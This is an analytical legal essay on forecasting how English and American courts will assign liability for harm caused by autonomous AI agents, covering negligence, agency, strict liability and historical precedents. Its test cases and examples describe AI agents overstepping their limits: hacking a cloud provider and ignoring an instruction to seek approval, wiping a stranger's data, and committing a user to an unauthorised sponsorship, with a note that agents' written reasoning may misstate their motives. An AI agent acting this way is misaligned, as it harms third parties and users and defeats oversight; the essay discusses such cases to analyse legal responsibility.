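# Forecasting how courts will assign liability for autonomous AI agents

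## What is being forecast and the legal rules it depends on

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code, with little human supervision. Sometimes an agent does harm that nobody ordered, such as signing a contract its owner never wanted or deleting a stranger's records. Only people and legal entities such as companies can owe damages, so a court has to choose among those involved with the agent. Courts have almost no earlier cases about AI agents to follow. A 2026 overview in the Solicitors Journal, an English legal magazine, found no judgment directly on point. Forecasts therefore have to rely mostly on rules that judges made for employees, reservoirs, cars and consumer goods.

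Four parties matter most: the developer who builds the underlying model, the deployer who puts an agent based on that model to work, the user who gives the agent its task, and the third party who is harmed. Real systems involve more parties. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened a working group of more than twenty lawyers and other specialists, and IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes seven roles, including the firms that supply the tools an agent uses. One company often fills several of these roles.

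Developers, deployers and users usually have contracts with one another that say who bears which loss. A stranger harmed by an AI agent has no such contract and has to rely on tort law, the rules on civil wrongs other than breach of contract. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (2026), by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a non-binding statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) on how English law applies to unintended harm from AI. According to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), contract comes first, and where there is no contract the main route is negligence.

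### The basic rules

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a driver who looks at a phone instead of the road and kills someone. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused an injury the law recognises. The defendant normally pays only for harm that a reasonable person could have anticipated. According to the IMDA paper, courts generally ask whether the *type* of harm was foreseeable and do not require anyone to have foreseen how it came about. This weakens the defence that nobody could have predicted what an agent did. For example, a company that runs a trading agent may never imagine the agent stealing from other people's accounts, but it can imagine the agent losing money.

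Strict liability is liability without proof of carelessness. Someone who keeps a tiger pays when it mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that somebody else committed. Its most common form is respondeat superior, the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their job. If a driver on company business carelessly hits another car, the company must pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. The rule applies only if the employee committed a wrong. SCL reports that the UKJT concluded nobody is vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because software is not a person and so cannot commit a wrong. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

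Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defects in design, manufacture or warnings, for example when a kettle's handle snaps off and the boiling water scalds its owner. In the United States, the injured person can often win without proving that the seller was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), the move away from requiring that proof began in the 1960s, and many states have passed laws since the 1980s to limit what claimants can recover.

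The economic loss rule limits these claims. Tort law usually does not compensate financial loss unless the claimant has also suffered injury or damage to property. If a road crew carelessly cuts a power cable and a bakery down the street loses a day's sales, the bakery will probably recover nothing.

### Three meanings of "dangerous"

Three separate rules use the word "dangerous", and a forecast that mixes them up will name the wrong defendant.

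Under Florida's *dangerous instrumentality doctrine*, the owner of a dangerous thing is liable for the negligence of anyone the owner allows to use it, so a Floridian who lends a car to a friend may have to pay if the friend runs down a cyclist. According to the Florida House of Representatives (2019), the doctrine applies when the defendant owns such a thing and hands it over to someone else, who then negligently injures a third person. It has applied to cars since 1920, when the Florida Supreme Court held a company liable for an accident in which an employee had taken a company car on a personal errand. Respondeat superior would not have made the company liable, because the errand was outside the employee's job. Writing for the same court in *Emerson v. Lambert*, Couriel (2023) noted that Florida is now the only state that still holds car owners liable in this way. The doctrine is difficult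 to apply to AI because it requires a negligent user, and there may not be one when an agent operates the machine.

An *abnormally dangerous activity* is one that stays very risky even when people do it carefully, such as blasting rock with dynamite. Whoever carries it on is liable for the resulting harm, even if everyone took care. Most American lawyers would start from the test in Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow but need not. Under that section, as reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's teaching notes, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Shavell (2018) argues that the common-usage condition is a serious policy mistake because it exempts every common activity, however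 dangerous. While that condition stands, claims under this test over AI agents get harder to win as agents become more common. The test also excludes many of the losses that agents are likely to cause, because it is limited to physical harm.

England's nearest equivalent is the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century case about a burst reservoir. If a landowner brings something unusual onto the land that is likely to do damage if it escapes, the landowner is strictly liable for the damage when it does. Some members of the IMDA group thought an agent's unexpected behaviour was somewhat like such an escape, but others were wary of calling AI a "dangerous thing".

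In the nineteenth century, a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to the person who bought from it directly. Courts made an exception for *"inherently dangerous" products*, which threaten life by their nature, such as poisons and explosives. A manufacturer that carelessly sold a jar of poison under a medicine's label could owe damages to a patient it had never dealt with. The exception let more people sue, but the manufacturer was still liable only for its own carelessness.

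Judges have caused some of this confusion. In *Sager v. Blanco*, a Florida appeal court later described the 1920 car ruling as a merger of employer liability with strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, an older term for abnormally dangerous activities.

### How courts extend a rule

Common-law courts usually deal with an unfamiliar thing by comparing it to things an existing rule already covers. They ask whether it shares the features that justified the rule. In *Newton v. Caterpillar Financial Services Corporation* (Quince, 2018), the Florida Supreme Court did this with a loader, an 8,000-pound machine with a bucket on the front. The loader's operator had dropped a tree stump into a trailer where Anthony Newton was standing, severing one of his fingers. Newton sued the finance company that had leased out the loader. Florida courts had already applied the dangerous instrumentality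 doctrine to farm tractors, golf carts and construction hoists, among other things, and the court had to decide whether a loader was like those.

Quince listed the factors: whether the thing is a motor vehicle, whether it often operates near the public, how its dangers compare with those of things already covered, and how heavily the legislature has regulated it. She concluded that a loader qualified, and the court agreed by four votes to three. Her opinion never applies the regulation factor to loaders. An appeal court had considered much the same factors two years earlier and reached the opposite result. The dissenters argued mainly that the court had no jurisdiction, but they also complained that the majority had looked at a list of other machines and concluded "instinctively" that a loader belonged on it. Either outcome was about equally likely, even though the rule was a century old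 and the facts were largely undisputed.

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, used "the law" to mean only the "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He asked his audience to think like a "bad man" who cares nothing for morality but wants to know when he will have to pay. *The Descending Trail* (1997), a lecture, calls this the prediction theory of law. The theory suits clients and their lawyers better than judges, who can hardly settle a case by predicting their own rulings, but that limitation doesn't matter to a forecaster.

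Holmes observed that predicting what a court will do requires leaving out facts that would not affect its decision. A lawyer doesn't mention that the client wore a white hat when making a contract, because the court would rule the same way whatever the client wore. In a case about a purchase made by an AI agent, the agent's chatty manner may be equally irrelevant, but whether a human approved the purchase almost certainly matters.

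Holmes also warned that the logical form of a legal decision hides a judgment about policy, often an unconscious one. "You can give any conclusion a logical form," he wrote. Judges in his day told juries that an employer owed an injured worker nothing unless the employer had been negligent. Juries generally found for the worker anyway, so someone who relied only on the rule would usually have predicted the wrong winner. Holmes attributed these verdicts to a widespread feeling that certain businesses ought to insure the safety of the people they deal with.

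### Three test cases

Three invented cases cover most of what an agent might do to land its makers or owners in court.

**Case A.** A manufacturer uses an AI purchasing agent to restock packaging. The agent signs a three-year supply contract at twice the market price. The seller wants to be paid, but the manufacturer wants to get out of the contract.

This is a dispute about contract and about the law of agency, which governs when one person can bind another. Software is not a legal agent, so a court would have to apply agency rules by analogy or reach the same result through contract law. It would first ask what the manufacturer had allowed. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, suggests that the evidence could include explicit commands, permission settings, and a habit of letting similar purchases through. The court would then ask how the manufacturer presented its purchasing system to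 suppliers, because an agent has apparent authority to bind a principal when the principal led others to believe it had that power. It would also ask whether the manufacturer kept the packaging after discovering the mistake, which could count as approving the deal after the fact, and whether the seller knew that the price was an error. The contract itself may settle the matter. The IMDA paper describes a hypothetical company that reviews its agent's purchases once a week and writes a right to reverse them into its contracts. The economic loss rule is not an obstacle in this case, because contract law ordinarily compensates financial loss.

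**Case B.** A user gives an agent a routine task. The agent encounters a login page, breaks into the computer system of a company that has never dealt with any of the other parties, and destroys the company's customer data.

Real agents have done comparable things, and the IMDA group worked through a closely related case. Alice asks her agent to book a popular class when bookings open at midnight. Her details are stored with a cloud provider whose service is down, so the agent hacks the provider, disrupts its business and exposes other customers' data. Alice had told the agent to ask before any high-impact action. Its written reasoning shows that it considered asking but didn't because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

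A court would need to know what each party controlled and how they used that control. The developer chose the training and the safety tests. The company that offered the assistant chose its tools, its permissions and the points at which a human had to approve. Alice controlled her instructions and could, in theory, have watched what the assistant did. The court would also want the logs, though an agent's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect why it acted. Even with this evidence, the claim could fail. The group doubted that the company behind the assistant had a close enough relationship with the cloud provider to owe it a duty of care, since that might mean owing one to the whole world. Members also disagreed about foreseeability. Some saw hacking as an abnormal escalation for an assistant that books restaurants, while others replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably.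 Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a judge describes its type. If wiped data does not count as damaged property, the economic loss rule may also defeat an otherwise sound negligence claim.

**Case C.** An agent steers a delivery robot along a pavement. The robot hits a passer-by and breaks her leg.

The economic loss rule does not apply to bodily injury, and this case has the most precedent. A court would ask who owned the robot, whether any human was supervising it and could have stopped it, and whether the failure lay in the brakes, the sensors, the model or the instructions. A Florida court could ask the same questions about the robot as about the loader, and would then have to find a negligent user. In England, according to SCL, strict product liability typically covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product. It would probably cover a robot sold with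 the agent built in, but probably not an agent that the robot's owner rents separately as an online service.

The court would also need to know how much the system did by itself. Pinsent Masons, a British law firm, reports the UKJT's view that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But SCL reports from the same statement that developers of general-purpose models will generally be less exposed to liability when harm comes from uses they could not foresee. The two views can be reconciled if the first refers mainly to whoever built the robot's control system and the second to whoever trained the underlying model. A forecast that refers only to "the developer" does not distinguish between them.

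### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast specifies which court will rule, under which doctrine, against which defendant, and by when. For case B, it might be that before the end of 2030 a California appeal court will hold a deployer liable in negligence to a stranger whose data its agent destroyed. The Solicitors Journal overview ends with a forecast that can't be checked, that the common law has adapted before and will do so again. This is very likely true, but no ruling could show it to be false.

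A forecast has to name the court and the date because the answer can change. The forecast that Florida's courts would treat loaders as dangerous instrumentalities looked wrong in 2016 and right in 2018. The doctrine matters because it determines when later defendants will be liable. If the passer-by in case C wins in negligence, a company that takes more care could still avoid liability in a later case, but taking more care would help it much less if the passer-by wins in strict product liability.

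*Emerson v. Lambert* shows how much money can depend on which defendant is held liable. A young man driving the family car hit a motorcyclist and left him quadriplegic. The trial court entered judgment for about $18.9 million against the driver and his mother, who had lent him the car. His father owned it, and a statute capped the father's share at $600,000. Couriel and his colleagues held that the mother was not liable under the doctrine. A forecast that "a parent will be liable" would have been correct, but of little use to the motorcyclist because it would not have told him whether that parent owed about $18.9 million or at most $600,000.

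A forecaster also has to say in advance what counts as a ruling. A judge's refusal to dismiss a claim only lets the claimant continue arguing it. A settlement, however large, leaves the legal question open, so it should be scored as no result. The UKJT's view on vicarious liability meets these standards fairly well, lacking only a date. It specifies a legal system and a doctrine, it covers every possible defendant, and a single English judgment could contradict it.

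## Agency law and vicarious liability as written today

An employer's liability under respondeat superior depends on a wrong by a person. English courts therefore can't treat a company that uses an AI agent as the agent's employer under the present rules, and American courts probably won't, even though AI agents now do many of the jobs that employees do and applying the doctrine would be an obvious way to compensate their victims.

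### Respondeat superior step by step

Suppose the user in case B gives the task to a human assistant instead of an AI agent. The assistant gets stuck at the login page, breaks into the stranger's computer system and wipes the customer data. To make the user pay under respondeat superior, the stranger has to show that the assistant was the user's legal agent, that the assistant committed a wrong, that the user employed the assistant, and that the break-in fell within the scope of the job.

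Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agency relationship exists when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so (quoted in Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). Both parties must be persons, which section 1.04 defines as individuals, governments, and organisations or other entities with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe obligations (Kolt, 2026, *Governing AI Agents*).

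Respondeat superior requires the employee to have committed a wrong, which is easy to overlook because human employees obviously can. The stranger could sue the assistant personally for the break-in and, under respondeat superior, could also sue the employer. If the assistant had done nothing wrong, say because a power cut had destroyed the data, the employer would not be vicariously liable.

A worker is an employee if the company controls how the work is done, or has the right to. If the company specifies only the result, the worker is usually an independent contractor, and the company generally isn't liable for the contractor's negligence.

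Scope is often the most disputed point. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, employees act within the scope of their employment when they do assigned work or otherwise act subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they follow an independent course that they don't intend to serve the employer at all. The assistant broke in to finish the employer's task, so the stranger can reasonably argue that the break-in was within scope, though a judge might decide that hacking was too remote from a routine errand.

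The AI agent would do well on control and scope, since a company can often restrict software more tightly than a person, and the agent was pursuing the task it had been given. But it fails on personhood. According to beSpacific's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a summary of an article by Dalton Powell, the Restatement currently treats computer programs as "mere instrumentalities". Under comment e to section 1.04, a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as any other tool's malfunction, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated the fault. An AI agent that wipes a database is therefore in the same legal position as a crane that drops its load, and the victim has to ask what the operator, the owner or the manufacturer did wrong.

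Vicarious liability also requires a tortfeasor, a person who has committed a tort. When an AI agent does harm and every human involved took reasonable care, there is no tortfeasor. Legislation could make some AI systems legal persons. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* notes that the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, has raised this idea. Legal personhood alone would not establish a tort, because a court would still have to say what duties the AI system owed and what would count as breaching them.

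A company can still be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case about hiring software, the alleged agent was the vendor, not the software.

Two other rules in the Restatement can make a principal liable without respondeat superior. Under section 7.05, a principal is liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training or supervising a legal agent, as when a haulage firm hires a driver without checking for a licence. A claimant hardly needs this rule for software, since ordinary negligence already covers a careless choice of equipment. The second rule, apparent authority, matters more, mainly for contracts, and applies only if the outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority.

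### What the UKJT concluded

The UKJT published its final statement on 7 July 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges, chairs the UKJT, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not binding, but English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes.

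*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that the UKJT rejects vicarious liability for an AI system's own acts because the system has no legal personality. A company can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

In any sizeable company, somebody chose the AI agent, set its permissions and decided how often a human would check its work. If one of those employees was careless and owed the victim a duty of care, the employer is vicariously liable. A claimant's lawyer will therefore look for an employee who was careless in deploying or supervising the agent, and in a badly run deployment several usually will have been.

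After its public consultation, the UKJT added non-delegable duties to its final statement as a further route to liability, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The holder of a non-delegable duty stays liable for its breach even after giving the work to someone or something else. Employers owe their workers such a duty to provide a safe system of work, hospitals owe one to their patients, and Mandagere also lists those who carry out dangerous operations on the highway. The UKJT's example is an NHS trust that uses an outside company's AI diagnostic tool. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the trust could be liable to a patient harmed by a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute.

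English courts have usually described these duties as duties to ensure that care is taken, so the patient in this example would normally have to show that somebody was careless. The developer of a defective tool may well have been. But if the developer also took every reasonable precaution, there is again no tortfeasor, and a court would have to decide whether a tool can itself fall short of reasonable care. Mishcon de Reya says the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent "in allowing the use of AI", but this doesn't settle whether the trust is liable when nobody else was negligent either.

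For everyone else, the UKJT relies on negligence, and the likely defendant depends on how specialised the product is. A company that builds a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors radiologists would struggle to spot. A&O Shearman note that a duty may also be more likely if the company has issued updates to fix such risks. The developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed, but Mandagere reports that it may owe a duty when both the use and the harm were foreseeable. A&O Shearman warn that firms between the model's developer and the end user may have to bear losses themselves, because they face downstream claims and may not be able to recover the cost from the developer.

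Misuse by criminals gets similar treatment. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes how the UKJT compared AI developers to a knife manufacturer, who generally isn't liable for stabbings despite knowing that some customers will commit them. The UKJT thought it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger by releasing a model without suitable safeguards, but expected such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison, since misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage than misuse of a knife. They still expect liability to be very rare, because English courts are reluctant to recognise a duty owed to an indefinite class of people.

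The UKJT was more definite about harm that an AI system causes on its own. It considered it "highly likely" that the developer "and/or" the deployer would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This prediction would be correct if either or both were held liable, and the exception could exclude many of the cases that matter.

Mandagere reports that the UKJT supports the prediction by treating an AI system's autonomy much as courts treat a child's decisions. When an adult carelessly leaves matches within a child's reach and the child lights a fire, courts don't usually treat the child's decision as breaking the link between the adult's carelessness and the damage. The comparison fits the rest of the statement, because parents in common-law systems are liable for their own carelessness but are not generally vicariously liable for their children.

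Some victims will therefore get nothing. Freshfields quote the UKJT as accepting that "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning on the victim, when nobody was at fault and no contract or strict liability rule applies. A&O Shearman report that the UKJT also acknowledged that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to make AI providers pay without developing the law further.

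### The American Law Institute's project

The United States has no comparable statement yet, but the American Law Institute approved a project on AI liability in October 2024. The project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, aims to identify principles, grounded in existing tort law, for assigning responsibility for harm caused by AI systems. Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale are drafting it. Their advisers include judges, claimants' lawyers, and lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

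The Institute chose to write "Principles" because it didn't think there was enough law to restate. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* quotes Geistfeld as saying in 2024 that there was not yet enough case law. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it should help with the injured passer-by in case C but won't address the unwanted contract in case A. It will help with case B only if deleted data counts as damaged property.

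The American Law Institute's AI project is still at an early stage. The Institute scheduled a meeting for 26 June 2026 for advisers and members to discuss a draft. Members did not vote on an AI draft at the annual meeting in May, according to the Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026), which lists the project as ongoing. The Institute began its Restatement on tort remedies in 2019 and finished drafting it in 2026. If the AI project takes as long, it will finish in about 2031. Courts might use it sooner, because the Institute's members approve drafts in stages. The Supreme Court of Hawaii adopted the remedies Restatement's approach to punitive damages before the Institute had published the official volume.

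Two articles in the ALI Adviser give some hints about where the project might go. One gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for liability over foundation models, and the other criticises the usual argument for strict liability because it ignores the cost of insurance. Neither represents the Institute's position, but they suggest that a rule treating every deployer as its agent's employer would meet resistance.

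### The case for treating an AI agent as an employee

Several scholars think courts or legislatures should adopt such a rule anyway. Mihailis Diamantis, in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), points out that a company can escape liability for its clerks' work by replacing them with software. He would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. Anat Lior, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), considers comparing AI to products, animals and slaves, but prefers to compare it to legal agents because courts could then apply respondeat superior, an existing form of strict liability. Under either proposal, the victim wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company was careless.

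Agency law offers some support for holding a company liable when its AI agent harms strangers. Desai and Riedl explain that if principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the rest, outsiders would stop relying on agents. It would be just as unfair for a company to keep the profits from an AI agent and leave strangers to bear the damage. But a court persuaded by this argument would still have to find a wrong for the company to answer for, and controlling an agent or profiting from it is not in itself a wrong.

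Pinchas Huberman's article in the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal* (2021) tries to show how a court could hold a machine's principal vicariously liable. He draws on the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. For example, people predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win. If a machine's behaviour makes sense in these terms, a court could judge that behaviour careless and hold the principal liable. But the stance is a way of making predictions, and it also works for things that no court would judge careless, such as the thermostats Dennett applied it to.

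In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept that AI programs have no intentions and propose holding the people and organisations behind them to objective standards, such as reasonable care. This avoids the question of what software believes, and it would require less change from courts than the other proposals because negligence law already judges defendants mainly by their conduct. The proposal is ordinary negligence if the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. But if the court asks whether the program's conduct would have been careless in a human, and holds the company liable whenever the answer is yes, that is in effect vicarious liability, and the court would be making new law.

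Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly because software can't consent to a relationship and isn't deterred by lawsuits or lost pay the way human agents are. They would treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. For instance, an agent that buys blueberries online must use the shop's interface, where the shop can check who is buying and what they have authorised. Kolt finds agency law useful for identifying problems of authority and loyalty but agrees that its usual incentives may not work on software.

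These objections are stronger against using agency law to control AI agents than against using it to compensate their victims. Vicarious liability also gives employers a reason to choose, train and supervise their workers carefully. A company that had to pay for its AI agent's mistakes would have a similar reason to test the agent, whatever the agent itself responded to. The interface safeguard works only if the agent uses the interface, so it would help in case A but not in case B, where the agent caused the harm by breaking in.

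Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses employment law to argue that users should not be liable for some of their AI agents' actions. If a delivery driver stops for coffee, the employer usually remains liable for an accident on the way, because the stop is a minor "detour". If the driver takes the van to the coast for the weekend, that is a "frolic" and the employer's vicarious liability ends. Yao argues that an AI agent is on a frolic when it replaces the user's goal with one that has no logged connection to the user's request. The user would then not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. When the agent instead pursues the user's goal in an unauthorised way, Yao compares it to an independent contractor and would generally hold the developer or deployer who failed to restrict it liable.

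The most useful part of this proposal is its attention to evidence. A court would use the agent's logs to find the step that caused the harm and ask whether it served the user's goal, whether the agent had permission to take it, and whether a risky step went ahead without confirmation. Missing logs would count against whoever controlled the logging. The comparison to an employee's frolic is weaker. A driver on a frolic is still personally liable, so the victim still has someone to sue, whereas Yao has to find a new defendant through product liability, which has limits on software and financial loss. The frolic rule would also release users from vicarious liability, which they don't have as long as courts treat programs as tools.

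### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI agent has no money, but few employees could pay a large judgment either, which is one reason the law makes employers pay. The lack of personal deterrence isn't decisive, for the same reason it didn't invalidate the comparison above. Trying to create that deterrence might even do harm. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program designed to care about its own resources would have conflicts of interest with the people it worked for, which is the problem agency law tries to solve.

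The lack of an agreed standard of care is more serious. Suppose an AI tool misses fewer tumours than the average radiologist but overlooks one that any radiologist would have seen. The tool was careless compared with a human on that scan, unusually careful compared with a human over a year, and may have been average compared with other software. A court must choose one of these comparisons before it can find anyone vicariously liable, and the cases on human employees don't establish which to use. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which a system should, for example, get confirmation before doing anything irreversible or legally significant. This mainly tests whether the developer designed the product well, so it doesn't settle when the agent itself was careless.

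It is also unclear who the employer would be. In case B, the developer trained the model, the deployer set its permissions and the user chose the task. Each had some control, but perhaps none of them controlled the decision to break in. The Restatement lets several "coprincipals" appoint one agent together, but a developer and its millions of users haven't jointly appointed one. Courts have faced a milder version of this problem when one firm lends a worker to another. They ask which firm had the right to control the work. In 2005 the English Court of Appeal held that two firms could both be vicariously liable for one fitter's mate. That solution works less well when each firm controls a different aspect of the worker.

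Liability is harder to assign when agents act in a chain. For example, a user's AI agent might book a trip through an airline's agent, which passes the payment to a bank's agent, and somewhere along the way a stranger's account is emptied. Under the Restatement, Kolt explains, a human agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, and can generally appoint one only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. An AI agent can create or engage other agents within seconds, but it can't bear responsibility for what they do. English law may help if several of the firms were careless. Mishcon de Reya report that a claimant may then need to show only that each firm's breach materially contributed to the harm. That principle doesn't apply if none of the firms was careless.

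Some authors look back to Roman law, under which slaves did business for their masters without being legal persons. If a slave committed a wrong, the master could pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim. A master who let a slave manage a fund, called a *peculium*, was generally liable on the slave's contracts only up to the value of the fund, but a master who put a slave in charge of a shop was fully liable for the shop's business. Samir Chopra and Laurence White discuss these rules in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), and Ugo Pagallo has proposed a "digital peculium" for robots. The Roman rules show that a legal system can make owners pay for the acts of something it classes as property. They don't solve the missing-tortfeasor problem, because slaves were human, so a Roman judge could tell when one had done wrong. A common-law court also couldn't cap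 an owner's liability at the size of a fund without legislation, and handing over a copy of a program would be worth little to the victim.

### Cases A and B under the present rules

In Case A, the court must decide whether the purchasing agent's acceptance counts as the manufacturer's. It doesn't need vicarious liability to do so, because the seller isn't alleging a wrong.

If the buyer were human, a court would first ask whether the buyer had actual authority. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant told to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75, and probably has authority to do so, because a reasonable person in that position would have thought the boss agreed to the choice. This test is awkward to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court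 would more likely look at what the manufacturer set up the system to do.

Apparent authority is easier to adapt, because it depends on the seller's belief and the manufacturer's behaviour. If the manufacturer told suppliers to deal with its purchasing system and had honoured the system's earlier orders, it will probably have to honour this one, unless the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong. Treating the agent as a tool gives much the same result, since people are normally bound by what they sign, whatever they use to sign it. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT similarly thinks a court is likely to attribute a chatbot's statements to a business that presents the chatbot as speaking with the business's authority. Statutes on electronic contracts also tend to support enforcement.

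The manufacturer's suppliers are worse off in one respect when an AI agent does the buying instead of a human. A human agent who conceals the principal's existence or identity normally becomes a party to the contract, so the seller can sue the agent too. An AI agent can't be a party, so a seller who deals with an anonymous purchasing agent may have to find out who was behind it before suing anyone.

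Yao describes a real dispute of this kind, based on a *New York Times* report from March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would not treat a general request for access as authority to spend so much, and suggests that the developer or deployer may be liable for allowing it. That is a sensible way to assign liability between Heyneman and the company that supplied the agent, but whether the organisers had a contract would depend on what Heyneman had led them to believe.

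In case B, a claim that the deployer or user is vicariously liable for the AI agent's own act should fail in England and will probably fail in the United States. The American outcome is less certain because the Restatement isn't binding, its comment describes programs as instrumentalities only "at present", and a claimant has fifty states in which to find a sympathetic court. A reasonable estimate of the chance that an English appeal court will accept such a claim by the end of 2030 is one or two per cent. The chance that a US state appeal court will do so is perhaps five to ten per cent.

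The company whose data was destroyed would do better to sue over human carelessness. If an employee of the deployer gave the agent unrestricted network access without testing it, the company can sue the deployer for the deployer's own negligence and, vicariously, for the employee's. It can try similar claims against the user's employer if the user was at work and ignored warnings. It still has to establish a duty of care and get past the economic loss rule, and neither depends much on whether the agent resembles an employee. If the logs show that the developer, the deployer and the user all took reasonable care, the company will probably bear the loss.

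## Historical cases on reservoirs, boilers and other dangerous activities

Strict liability for dangerous activities would avoid the problem that defeats vicarious liability, because the victim wouldn't have to show that anyone had done wrong. Since the nineteenth century, courts in England and the United States have been deciding which activities it applies to, and they have changed their minds about several.

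### A reservoir and a boiler

In the 1860s, the owners of a Lancashire mill, John Rylands among them, had a reservoir built near Thomas Fletcher's coal mine, over five old mine shafts they didn't know about. When they filled it, the water burst down the shafts and flooded the mine. The owners had not been careless themselves, but Fletcher won. Mr Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that the owners kept the water there at their peril, a principle now known in England as the *Rylands* rule. He reasoned mainly from the law on animals, under which a farmer had to pay for crops trampled by his straying cattle, however carefully he had kept the cattle in. The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868, and Lord Cairns added that the rule covers only a "non-natural" use of land, which later judges took to mean an unusual one.

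In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a New York court refused to follow *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the English case that imposed liability without negligence for a burst reservoir. A paper company's steam boiler had exploded and landed on Harvey Losee's property. The jury found the company negligent but cleared two men Losee had also sued, so he argued on appeal that they were liable without negligence. Earl, writing for the court, rejected this argument: "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads." In his view, neighbours who suffer an unavoidable accident have already been compensated, because they share in the general good and may put the same machines on their own land. He added that a man run over by a carriage has to prove negligence, so it would be illogical to protect a man's buildings more than his body.

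Earl also rejected Blackburn's comparison. He thought an owner who lets cattle or tigers loose is already at fault, because cattle are known to stray and tigers to be savage, whereas a boiler has no such tendency. The two judges drew opposite conclusions from the same precedents about animals. A lawyer in 1872 could not have predicted the result just from knowing that courts reason by analogy and which analogy would come up.

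The boiler case is closer to AI than the reservoir case in one respect. The boiler had a hidden flaw in its metal, and the trial judge told the jury that the defendants weren't liable for a flaw that no known test would have revealed. A deployer that buys a model from a reputable developer and tests it properly would want the same instruction. But Losee, the victim, still won a verdict against the company that ran the boiler. Someone who correctly forecast that the court would refuse strict liability would have been wrong to infer that he would get nothing.

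Other American courts rejected the English rule, including the Supreme Court of New Jersey in *Marshall v. Welwood* (1876), another boiler case. The state's supreme court overruled that decision in 1983, in a case about mercury pollution. *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* (Gifford, 2018) attributes the wider nineteenth-century move to negligence to the new machines of the period.

### Blasting

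New York already had strict liability for blasting when Earl wrote. In 1849 its highest court had made a canal company pay for damage to a house from rocks thrown by its gunpowder, without proof of carelessness. Earl approved of that decision because the company had thrown the rocks as directly as if by hand. He considered the boiler case different because nobody had intended the boiler to move.

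For more than a century, liability for blasting could depend on how the blast damaged a property. Owners didn't have to prove negligence if the blast threw rocks at their house, but they did if it only shook the house until the walls cracked. New York's highest court abandoned this distinction in 1969. Maine required proof of negligence in all blasting cases until 2009, when its highest court joined the large majority of states that impose strict liability. Even for blasting, the dangerous activity to which courts most consistently apply strict liability, they were still extending the rule 160 years after the canal case.

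### Aircraft

In 1922 the commissioners who draft model laws for American states proposed making aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, and twenty-three states adopted the rule. The American Law Institute's first Restatement of Torts, in 1938, described even the best aeroplane as something that could not be completely controlled. By 1943 the commissioners considered their proposal obsolete and withdrew it.

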